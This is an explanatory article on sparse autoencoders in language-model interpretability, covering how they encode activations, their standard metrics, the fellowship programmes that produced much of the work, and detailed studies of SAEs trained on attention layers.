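# Sparse autoencoder research from alignment fellowships and its reassessment in 2024–2025

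## Sparse autoencoders and the fellowships that studied them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long, learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, began applying SAEs to language models in earnest in 2023. They hoped that each direction would correspond to something a person could name, such as Arabic script or a closing bracket. Much of the public work that followed came out of short AI safety fellowships, chiefly MATS in Berkeley and LASR Labs in London, where newcomers spend about three months on a project under an established researcher. Some of the same people later compared SAEs with much simpler methods on practical tasks, and the SAEs often performed worse. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability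 team, led by MATS mentor Neel Nanda, gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called an activation vector. In MLP layers, each of these numbers is the output of one neuron. An obvious way to find out what the model represents would be to collect the texts on which each neuron fires.

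That works for some neurons but fails for many because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network with more features than neurons can therefore give each feature its own direction, with some overlap, which does little harm as long as few features are present at once. For example, suppose two numbers represent three features, which point along (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The first number changes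 with all three features, while the second rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3. Neither number can be interpreted on its own, even though each direction represents a single feature.

Bricken and colleagues spent a good deal of time trying to train models without superposition, then gave up on the approach. The neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time, and a small example shows why. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time and determines the next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the token correctly in that case but otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2,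 or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. The alternative was to leave the model as it is and look for the feature directions after training.

### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds an activation

An SAE does this in two steps. Its encoder takes an activation vector a and computes a strength for every direction in the dictionary. Its decoder then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write the two steps as follows, with σ, here ReLU, as the nonlinearity:

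f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are vectors of constants, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, the basic unit of an SAE. One row of W_enc and the matching entry of b_enc determine when the latent fires, and one column of W_dec is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction â. The number of latents, called the SAE's width, is usually several times the number of entries in a, since the purpose is to find more features than the layer has neurons. Older papers also call latents "features", but a latent is something the SAE has learned, and it may or may not correspond to anything the model uses.

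The three directions from the toy case can define an SAE of width 3. They form the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, every entry of b_enc is −0.2, and b_dec is zero. For the input a = (2, 0.5), multiplying by W_enc gives 2, −0.8 and −1.6, and adding b_enc gives 1.8, −1.0 and −1.8. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so f = (1.8, 0, 0) and only one of the three latents fires. The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0), which is close to the original but loses a tenth of the first number and all of the second.

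The encoder is less accurate when two features are present together. If features 1 and 2 both occur at strength 1, the activation is (0.4, 0.8), and the encoder assigns each feature 0.2 instead of 1 because their directions partly cancel. Directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions interfere less, but the method still depends on features being rare.

In practice nobody knows the directions beforehand. Training finds them, by adjusting the matrices and constants over millions or billions of activation vectors so as to lower this loss:

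loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, which is the combined strength of all latents multiplied by λ. In the worked example the error is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29, and with λ at 0.1 the penalty adds 0.18. The penalty is needed because a wide SAE could otherwise copy its input through almost any set of directions; with the penalty, the loss is lowest when the SAE uses a few well-chosen latents. Bricken and colleagues also hold every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the latents any sparser.

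The L1 penalty also shrinks latents that should fire, so a trained SAE tends to underestimate how strongly features are active, much as the toy encoder returned 1.8 instead of 2. Two later designs address this. JumpReLU replaces ReLU with a function that outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. TopK drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents on each input, setting the others to zero.

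### What the standard numbers measure

Researchers describe a trained SAE first by its L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. An SAE with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 50 represents a typical token with about 50 of its 16,000 latents, few enough for a person to go through.

L0 counts latents regardless of how much each matters. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, the write-up of a two-week MATS project, describes an SAE with an L0 of about 90, trained on part of a two-layer model. In one example, the model had to complete the name "Dursley". With all latents in place, it gave the right token a probability of 0.88. With only one latent, the probability was still 0.78, and with every latent except that one, it fell to 0.008. On this input, at least, the computation was far less spread out than an L0 of 90 suggests.

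The other standard metric, loss recovered, is based on the model's own loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. To compute it, a researcher runs the model unchanged, then with the activations at one place set to zero, and then with those activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. If the three losses are 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1, zeroing raises the loss by 0.5 and the SAE raises it by only 0.1, so the loss recovered is (3.5 − 3.1) / (3.5 − 3.0), or 80%. Bricken and colleagues report 79% for the SAE they studied most closely, which had 4,096 latents, and 94.5% for one with 131,072.

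These percentages depend on how much zeroing raises the loss. If zeroing had raised the loss to 10, the same SAE, with the same spliced-in loss of 3.1, would have scored almost 99%. A percentage from one layer is therefore of little use for comparing SAEs across layers or models.

More importantly, an SAE can do well on both L0 and loss recovered while its latents remain uninterpretable. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether their SAE was working, did not find one, and used a combination of methods that included reading the latents by hand. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind likewise classed L0 and loss recovered as "cheap metrics". The team thought that autointerp, in which a language model writes and often scores a description of what makes a latent fire, added some signal but could introduce its own biases.

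The later reassessment depended largely on comparisons with linear probes, a simpler and older tool. A probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on a model's raw activations to detect one labelled property, such as whether a text is in French. The researcher collects activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, then fits a direction w and a constant b, usually by logistic regression, so that w·a + b is high for activations a from the first group and low for those from the second. A probe can find only the property the researcher chose to label, whereas an SAE needs no labels and so might in principle find properties that nobody had thought to look for.

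Researchers often score classifiers of this kind by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. If three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. AUC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a cut-off between "yes" and "no" first.

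### The two papers of 2023

Two groups brought SAEs to wide attention within weeks of each other. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which built on an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They trained SAEs mainly on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, using activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. To test whether the latents were meaningful, they used an autointerp procedure developed by researchers at OpenAI. GPT-4 read passages on which a latent fired and wrote a description, which GPT-3.5 then used to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other passages. The latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations.

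By this measure, the latents were on average easier to interpret than single dimensions, random directions, or directions found by two classical statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. Their advantage was large in the early layers, but by layer 4 they scored only about as well as independent component analysis, and in the last layer their advantage was minimal. The scores were also not high in absolute terms. The first five latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. A second experiment tested how the latents affected the model's output. The model had to complete sentences such as one in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to somebody, and the researchers edited its activations to push it toward answering with a different name. They needed to edit fewer latents than principal components to get the same change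 in output.

Cunningham and colleagues also reported limits. Replacing the activations of layer 2 in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss, so lower is better) from 25 to 40. On MLP layers, many latents were dead, meaning they never fired. As the researchers varied the penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, and no setting stood out. They took this as some evidence, though not proof, that an activation space has no single correct decomposition into sparse parts.

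In a study that followed on 4 October, Bricken and colleagues examined a smaller model much more closely. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. Their most detailed case is a latent for Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. The most closely matching neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone studying neurons alone would have missed the feature. When the researchers removed the latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. SAE training uses no information about what the rest of the model does with an activation, so this effect on the output is evidence that the latent picks up something the model uses and does not merely reflect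 patterns in the text. Bricken and colleagues say they chose latents like this one because they were easy to check.

Anthropic employees wrote the second paper. The first has a limited tie to a fellowship. Of its five authors, only Hoagy Cunningham lists MATS as an affiliation. The acknowledgements mention the programme's help only to him, and MATS's page for the paper lists no other fellow. Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs list EleutherAI, an open research group, and Ewart also lists the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Robert Huben gives no affiliation. Sharkey, who lists Apollo Research, was connected with MATS as a mentor. The paper appeared the next year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with Huben's name first, so some later papers cite it as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

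In the first paper, a training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, which helps explain the work that followed. Few topics in language model research were so new and needed so little computing power, and a fellow could get a result in a few weeks.

### How MATS and LASR Labs produce research

MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, organises its fellows into streams, each working under one mentor or mentoring team. In a retrospective on the winter of 2023–24, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain that the program's managers choose mentors first, allocate places to them, and then admit fellows according to the mentors' criteria. That winter, 429 people applied and 63 took part. Acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% for the most selective mentor to 33% for the least selective.

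Most fellows went straight to the research phase in Berkeley, where they wrote a research plan, worked under their mentor and presented their findings to other researchers. Nanda's stream had a training phase first. He took on 30 people for a month of remote study ending in a research sprint, which helped him choose the 10 who went on. Short projects of this kind produced some of the early experiments with SAEs on attention layers. After the research phase, many fellows applied for an extension in London or Berkeley to continue their projects with further mentoring. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the programme now lasts 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 or 12 months.

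By 2025 Nanda was selecting his MATS participants in stages. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asks applicants to spend 12 to 20 hours on a research problem they choose. About 32 of them enter a five-week online phase, which ends with a two-week full-time sprint in pairs, and about eight go on to 12 weeks in Berkeley. There each pair writes a paper and gets an hour and a half of Nanda's time a week. He says he had by then supervised more than 30 MATS papers.

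An arrangement like this gives mentors a lot of influence over what newcomers study. In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of the fellows' presentations were on interpretability, and MATS's managers decided to make it less dominant in later cohorts. They knew the programme might steer the whole field, since it took in about 60 fellows and they estimated that there were roughly 500 technical AI safety researchers at the time.

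Nanda's case shows the influence over time. While SAEs were still gaining ground, the DeepMind team described its two main goals as scaling them to larger models and doing more basic science on them, so an applicant to his stream could reasonably infer that such work would be welcome. In the 2025 call, he writes that he has become fairly pessimistic about reverse-engineering models completely and prefers work on the broad properties of models or on useful applications. He calls SAEs "a useful tool, but easy to waste effort using" where a simpler method would do. Applicants picked their own problems for the entry task, Nanda said he was glad of surprises, and interest in SAEs was strong well outside MATS, so this does not show that mentors dictated the topics. But a fellow who wanted to impress him had good reason to use an SAE in early 2024 and to try a probe first by late 2025.

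LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) relies less on individual mentoring. It puts participants into teams of three or four with a supervisor, and every team works toward one academic-style paper. In summer 2024 it advertised teams of four and a 12-week term, from 1 July to 20 September. The paper by Chanin and colleagues fits this pattern closely. Four authors from LASR Labs share equal credit, and the last listed author is Joseph Bloom, who was their LASR mentor according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Bloom had been a fellow under Nanda in MATS's fifth cohort, in winter 2023–24.

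Bloom also wrote SAELens, a code library for training and running SAEs. It was one of several open tools that made such quick progress possible. Neuronpedia is a website with pages for many latents. Each page shows the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, so readers can form an idea of its meaning without writing code. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, is a large collection of trained SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. Chanin and colleagues trained a toy SAE of four latents with SAELens, looked up individual latents on Neuronpedia, and took most of their evidence from the Gemma Scope SAEs of widths 16,000 and 65,000, so they did not have to train hundreds of SAEs themselves.

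## Sparse autoencoders on attention layers

The 2023 papers applied SAEs mainly to MLP layers and the residual stream, and did little with attention layers, the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In the winter of 2023–24, Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski tried SAEs on attention layers in a two-week sprint during the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream. They began with a two-layer model, moved on to larger ones, and then used the latents to study questions that earlier researchers had left open. Nanda had suggested the project and supervised it with Arthur Conmy. *Attention Output SAEs* (Conmy, 2024) collected the project's four posts in June 2024. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper that grew out of those posts, appeared the same month. According to its acknowledgements,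 MATS and the Long Term Future Fund provided part of the support.

### What an attention layer outputs

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, and the weights add up to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The head also computes a value vector for each of those tokens, and its result, z, is the weighted sum of these vectors.

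Suppose a text reads "blackboard: shared black" and the model has to predict "board". At the second "black", one head gives "board" a weight of 0.9 and the first token a weight of 0.1. If their value vectors are (4, 1) and (1, 0), then z = 0.9 × (4, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (3.7, 0.9), nearly all of which comes from "board".

An attention layer joins the z vectors of all its heads end to end into one vector, z_cat. It then multiplies z_cat by a matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, an open model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, each z has 64 numbers, so z_cat has 768.

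Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on z_cat, just before that last multiplication. The multiplication is linear, so they expected to find the same features on either side of it. They chose z_cat because they wanted to know which heads each latent depended on, and z_cat gives each head its own block of numbers, while the matrix mixes the heads together. They trained one SAE per layer rather than one per head because a single feature might depend on several heads at once, a possibility known as attention head superposition. Kissane and Krzyzanowski found this notion somewhat confusing during the sprint and preferred to look at cases before settling on a definition.

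### Tracing a latent to heads and earlier words

A latent's decoder direction has as many entries as z_cat, so it divides into one slice per head. The length of a slice indicates how much of the direction lies in that head's output. Kissane and colleagues define the share of latent i that belongs to head k as

h(i, k) = ‖d(i, k)‖ / (‖d(i, 1)‖ + ‖d(i, 2)‖ + … + ‖d(i, n)‖)

where d(i, k) is the slice for head k, n is the number of heads, and the bars stand for length. Take a layer with three heads of two numbers each and a latent whose decoder direction is (0.48, 0.64, 0.6, 0, 0, 0). The slices have lengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so the shares are 0.8 / 1.4 = 57%, 0.6 / 1.4 = 43%, and zero. This calculation needs only the SAE's weights and no text.

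Direct feature attribution (DFA) instead starts from a particular text and asks what made the latent fire there. Before the constant and the ReLU, a latent's activation is the product of its encoder row w with z_cat, and this too divides by head:

w · z_cat = w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + … + wₙ · zₙ

If the same latent's encoder slices are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the heads output (3.7, 0.9), (2, 0.5) and (1, 1), then head 1 contributes 3.7, head 2 contributes 0.5 and head 3 contributes nothing. Head 1 supplies 88% of this total, compared with 57% by decoder weights. The two measures can disagree because DFA uses the encoder and the weight measure uses the decoder. On one latent, Kissane and Krzyzanowski found that a head mattered by DFA but not by decoder weights, and they could not explain why.

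Because each z is a weighted sum over tokens, the same arithmetic works for source positions. If head 1's output is the one from the "blackboard" example, its 3.7 consists of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from "board" and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from the first token. A researcher can see which earlier word activated a latent, and the team added this view to the pages it used for reading latents. The method takes the attention pattern as given, so it shows that information came from "board" but not why the head attended there.

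### The trained SAEs

The sprint's SAE was trained on the second attention layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer language model built for interpretability research. Its width was 16,384, which is 32 times the length of z_cat in that model. Training used 2 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% code, and took one night on a single GPU. The SAE had an L0 of about 12 and a loss recovered of about 87%, and about 24% of its latents were dead. Kissane and Krzyzanowski examined 50 latents and judged 82% of the live ones interpretable.

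The later SAEs for GPT-2 Small had a width of 24,576, or 49,152 in layers 5 and 7. Joseph Bloom trained one for layer 6 of Gemma-2B, an open Google model, with a width of 16,384. Kissane and colleagues report these results, numbering layers from 0:

| Model | Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L | 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| GPT-2 Small | 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
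| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 Small | 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
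| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| Gemma-2B | 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

The interpretability percentages are based on only 30 live latents per SAE, so the intervals are wide, and the true share for layer 8 could be well under half. The intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the raters, who were two of the paper's authors. The raters applied a fairly strict standard, counting a latent as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 of its strongest examples and in random examples of weaker firing. They still expected errors in both directions, since a person can read a pattern into a mixed set of texts or miss an abstract one.

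The Gemma-2B SAE has the lowest loss recovered in the table, and more than four times as many latents fire in it as in any layer of GPT-2 Small. This could be due to the model's size, the different training recipe or the choice of layer, but there is no way to tell from a single SAE. The positive results on attention therefore come mostly from GPT-2 Small, which has about 100 million parameters.

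The latents fell into recognisable families. Some fired on short stretches of text, such as questions that begin with "Which", and others fired throughout a passage about pets. In GPT-2 Small, there were latents for repeated tokens and for the next item in a sequence, such as 17 after 16. Most matched behaviour that researchers had already found in attention heads. Kissane and Krzyzanowski took this as a good sign but warned that known patterns are easier to notice. They were surprised to find a latent that helped to predict "half" in phrases such as "two and a half". They had expected MLP layers to do this, because it means combining two conditions, a number and then "and a".

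### A latent for "board"

The most detailed case is an induction latent in the two-layer model. When token A is followed by B in a text and A later reappears, language models often predict B. Heads that contribute to this by attending from the second A to the earlier B are called induction heads. Kissane and colleagues proposed that their latent fires when induction would give "board" as the next token, as after the second "black" in the earlier example.

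They wrote a simple rule that flags every place where this pattern occurs, then compared the flags with the latent's activity. Strong firings matched the rule closely, but many weak ones did not. Some of those were looser cases of induction that the rule had missed. The team also thought a dictionary of 16,384 latents was too small for the model, so features without their own latent might appear as weak firings of several others.

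The team also found 68 false negatives in a million tokens, where the rule flagged the pattern but the latent did not activate. They read all 68 and concluded that "board" was a poor prediction in each. One came from computer code that contained "onBoardUpdate" followed by other names such as "onChallengeAdd" and "onOfferAdd". The rule predicted "Board" after every later "on", although the surrounding text pointed to other continuations. Attributing such cases to flaws in the rule is reasonable, but the team did so only after reading them, and their description of the latent became looser as a result. The miss rate can't be calculated from this count alone, because it also depends on how often the pattern occurs. A latent can also fail to activate because of feature absorption, which the next section covers.

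Two competing descriptions fit the latent's behavior less well. A latent for induction in general would have fired throughout a repeated random sequence of tokens, but this one fired only where "board" was due. A latent for any confident prediction of "board" would have fired after a sentence about a student running her fingernails on "a chalk", but this one fired only when the researchers changed the sentence so that "chalkboard" had already occurred.

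They also removed the latent to check its effect on the model. This raised the loss, and 82% of the increase came from tokens where "board" was the correct answer. DFA attributed 94% of the variation in the latent's activity to one head, 1.6 (head 6 of layer 1), a known induction head. For activations above 5, more than 99.9% of the variation came from earlier "board" tokens. Together these results are good evidence that the description is right, at least where the latent fires strongly. But the tests are laborious, and the team did nothing comparable for most of the latents it rated interpretable.

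A quicker search suggested that "board" was one of many induction features. The researchers found 586 latents, about 5% of the live ones, with a share of at least 60% for head 1.6. For each, they took the token that the latent promoted most and tested whether the latent was inactive before the token's first appearance in a text and active before later ones. Of the 586, 450 passed in more than 60% of cases, compared with 3 of 500 latents that had little to do with the head. If a model has a separate induction feature for each of the 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, an SAE would need a width of 50,000 for these features alone.

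### How many roles a head has

Head 1.6 did more than induction. Other latents also depended on it, including one for variable names in code. On the tokens where that latent fired, replacing the head's output with its average raised the model's loss from 0.26 to 0.77. Doing the same to a neighbouring head left the loss unchanged.

To see how common this is, Krzyzanowski examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, he took the ten latents with the largest shares and looked for a common theme. In 14 heads, all ten seemed related. Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles.

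They tested one of these heads, 10.2, without an SAE. Its latents had suggested that it copied digits from earlier in a text and also completed web addresses. The researchers built a set of prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one by one. Removing 10.2 damaged the model's predictions the most in both sets. This confirms that the head contributes to both tasks, but the figure for the other heads still depends on one person's sorting of ten latents per head.

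The paper treats 90% as a lower bound, since a head could have further roles that its ten largest latents don't reveal. But the figure could also be too high. Another eight heads had only one or two latents that did not fit, and counting them as heads with one role lowers the figure to 85%. Head 5.10 was counted as having several roles because its ten latents tracked unrelated topics, but tracking topics could equally be considered a single role.

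Research on individual heads has found examples with one main role and with several unrelated roles. *Copy Suppression*, a 2023 paper by Callum McDougall and colleagues, presents head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small as having one main role across the whole training distribution. When earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head lowers that prediction, which accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. *HeadVis* (2026), by Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an early head in the commercial model Claude Haiku 3.5 that has three unrelated roles. It attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from one line break to the previous one.

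A second head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is harder to classify. It helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, label the sentiment of a text and follow a dialogue between two speakers. Different features are active in each task, but the head's weights map several of them to nearly the same direction, and each time the head copies whatever the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues lean towards a single role. Sorting the head's latents by topic would probably have suggested several roles, so 90% is better taken as a rough estimate than as a minimum. The broader point that many heads do several things has held up.

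### Two induction heads with different habits

GPT-2 Small has several induction heads, and it was unclear why a model would have so many. Two of them, 5.1 and 5.5, are in layer 5. When Kissane read through their main latents, those of 5.1 seemed to require a longer match, firing when at least two consecutive tokens had occurred before, as when a text contains "A B C" and later "A B".

Kissane and colleagues then measured attention directly, without the SAE. They made random sequences in which a stretch of one or more tokens repeats, and recorded each head's induction score, the average attention it gives to the token that induction would predict. With a single matching token, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 and head 5.5 scored 0.7. With two or more matching tokens, head 5.1 scored above 0.7.

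Next they found real passages with a two-token match and replaced the earlier token of the second pair, so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The two heads also differed in how much they raised the right prediction. In a random sample of ordinary text, head 5.1 attended mostly to longer matches.

This is probably the cleanest result of the project, because the final evidence doesn't depend on interpreting latents. Researchers used the SAE to decide where to look. They could have guessed at longer matches without it, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already described the behaviour in a two-layer model, where both heads they studied showed it. But using an SAE didn't guarantee that researchers would notice the difference. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, the other MATS sprint, also examined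 induction heads in GPT-2 Small and could not identify a clear difference between them. The finding explains one pair of heads in one small model, but not why the model has more induction heads in layers 6 and 7.

### The word "and" in the indirect-object task

The third investigation revisited a closely studied task in which GPT-2 Small should continue "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out which heads produce this answer. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass that information to the end of the sentence, and a last group copies a name from the context. The detecting heads also send a "positional signal" about the repeated name, but Wang's group did not determine what it consisted of.

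Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal in layer 5, which contains two of the detecting heads. They wrote the layer's output at the second "John" as a sum of latents plus the SAE's error, then removed one latent at a time and measured the logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John" as the next token. Hundreds of latents fired at this position in at least one prompt, but only three lowered the difference by more than 0.2 on average when removed. All three fired on a repeated token that had earlier stood next to "and". Two of them mattered when the repeated name had come before "and", and the third mattered when it had come after.

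This suggested that the signal depends on whether the repeated name came before or after "and". To test this without an SAE, the team ran the model on altered sentences, took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the repeated name, and inserted them into the run on the original sentence. If the inserted outputs carry the same signal, the logit difference should stay about the same. They scaled the logit difference so that 100% is its original value and 0% is its value when they set those outputs to zero.

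In one version, the researchers changed the names, added a sentence at the start, and put extra words between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the difference. In another, they only replaced "and" with "alongside", which preserved just 43%. If the signal were based on the absolute positions of the names, or on the distance between the two mentions, the second version should have preserved more of the difference than the first. If it were based only on the order of the names, it should have survived both changes.

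The paper goes further and claims that the signal depends solely on position relative to "and", which seems too strong. Other replacements preserved between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus"), so the model gets some of the information from similar words. A layer 3 latent that responds to both "or" and "and" fits this reading. But the main finding has independent support from Keith Wynroe, who made related observations, and from Ge and colleagues, who also found latents for "and" in this task.

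The team then traced the signal to head 9.9, which copies names. One part of its attention score depends on how latents from layer 5 interact with latents in the residual stream. Eight pairs of latents explained 62% of the variation in that part, and terms involving an SAE's error explained about 15%. The latents increased attention to the indirect object when it came second, but reduced attention to the other name when the indirect object came first. Wang's group had attributed the effect to suppression of the repeated name in both cases.

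The SAEs were not enough to fully explain how the model did the task. In the project's last post, *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), the researchers replaced the real attention outputs with SAE reconstructions one layer at a time. The logit difference hardly changed in layers 1 to 6 but dropped noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose in the later layers, but the model's predictions as a whole had shifted so much that the researchers attributed the rise to damage. They suspected that these layers hold features for particular names, and that such features are too rare for an SAE to learn well.

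The standard metrics gave little indication of this problem. Layer 0 has the best loss recovered in the table, 99%, and layers 9 to 11 score about as well as layers 3 to 6. Because these metrics average over ordinary text, they can miss the loss of information that a particular task needs, and the post advises researchers to check for this before they begin. Other researchers used the same task to compare SAEs with dictionaries built from labelled examples, as a later section describes.

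### Following a latent back through the model

Each investigation so far began with a chosen head or task. Krzyzanowski also built a tool that traces latents on any prompt by applying DFA repeatedly. This method, recursive DFA, holds fixed the attention patterns and the scaling factors that the model applies before each layer. The path from one attention layer back to an earlier one is then linear, so contributions can be summed.

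A user starts with an attention latent that fires at some token and finds the earlier token that contributed most. The user then splits the residual stream at that earlier token into latents, using SAEs that Bloom had trained, and sees which of them mattered. Next, the user breaks each of those latents down into contributions from the model's input and all earlier attention and MLP layers. The user can split any attention layer's contribution into attention latents and repeat the process.

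Kissane and colleagues try this on the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", after which the model should predict "he". A latent that fires on the last token gets 0.52 of its activation from "is", 0.31 from "friend", and only 0.11 directly from "Dave". One of the residual latents at "is" responds to tokens that follow a name, and part of its activation comes from an attention latent in layer 2 that fires after "Dave". Information about the name therefore seems to reach the last token through "is", which agrees with an earlier study that did not use SAEs.

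A trace like this shows one route among several. At "is", the SAE's error contributed 0.13, more than any single latent, and the latent the researchers followed contributed 0.06. That latent's largest source was the MLP in layer 5, where the method has to stop because MLP layers are not linear. *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* offered $1,000 for the most interesting example a reader could find with the tool. A prize makes sense for a tool that generates ideas, but each idea would still need a separate test, as the ones about induction heads and "and" did.

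### Attention patterns and later decompositions

The project left attention patterns largely unexplained. The SAEs describe the information that heads have gathered, and only the calculation for head 9.9 touched on why a head attends to one token rather than another. That depends on two other kinds of vector, a query for the current token and a key for each earlier token. The attention weight between two tokens grows with the dot product of the query and the key.

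*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* trained SAEs on these vectors. In induction heads, query latents usually meant "this is token X" and key latents meant "this follows token X", which together produce induction. Reconstructing the attention pattern from the latents worked well in the two-layer model but less well in GPT-2 Small. On one prompt, head 5.1 originally gave the right token 63% of its attention, compared with 13% in the reconstructed pattern.

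*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Lorsa, a later method that replaces the whole attention layer. A new layer with thousands of small heads is trained to reproduce the original layer's output from the same input. Each small head writes in a single direction, much like a latent, and only the heads with the strongest output are active at each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the layer's original 12, with 64 active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the original 32, with 128 active at a time.

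Unlike an SAE latent, a Lorsa head has an attention pattern, so a researcher can study both what it writes and why it attended where it did. But the heads are only partly separated. Reducing the size of the queries and keys hurt performance, so He and colleagues kept them at full size and shared them among groups of the small heads. In Pythia-160M, the 6,000 heads have only 96 distinct sets of query and key weights.

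About a quarter of the learned heads drew on several of the original heads, which supports the earlier decision to train one SAE on a whole layer. Some learned heads were also very specific. For "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three of them together picked out the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

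Lorsa heads are no easier to interpret than attention latents. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues compared autointerp scores layer by layer with those of SAEs of the same size. Lorsa did significantly better in 6 comparisons and worse in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. At the 5% threshold they used, about one of 24 comparisons would be significant by chance, so this amounts to a tie. The extra detail also requires more parameters, as a Lorsa layer has eight times as many as the layer it replaces. He and colleagues overstate the problem when they cite Krzyzanowski's survey as a failure to interpret more than 90% of GPT-2's heads. The survey found that most heads had several roles and described many of them.

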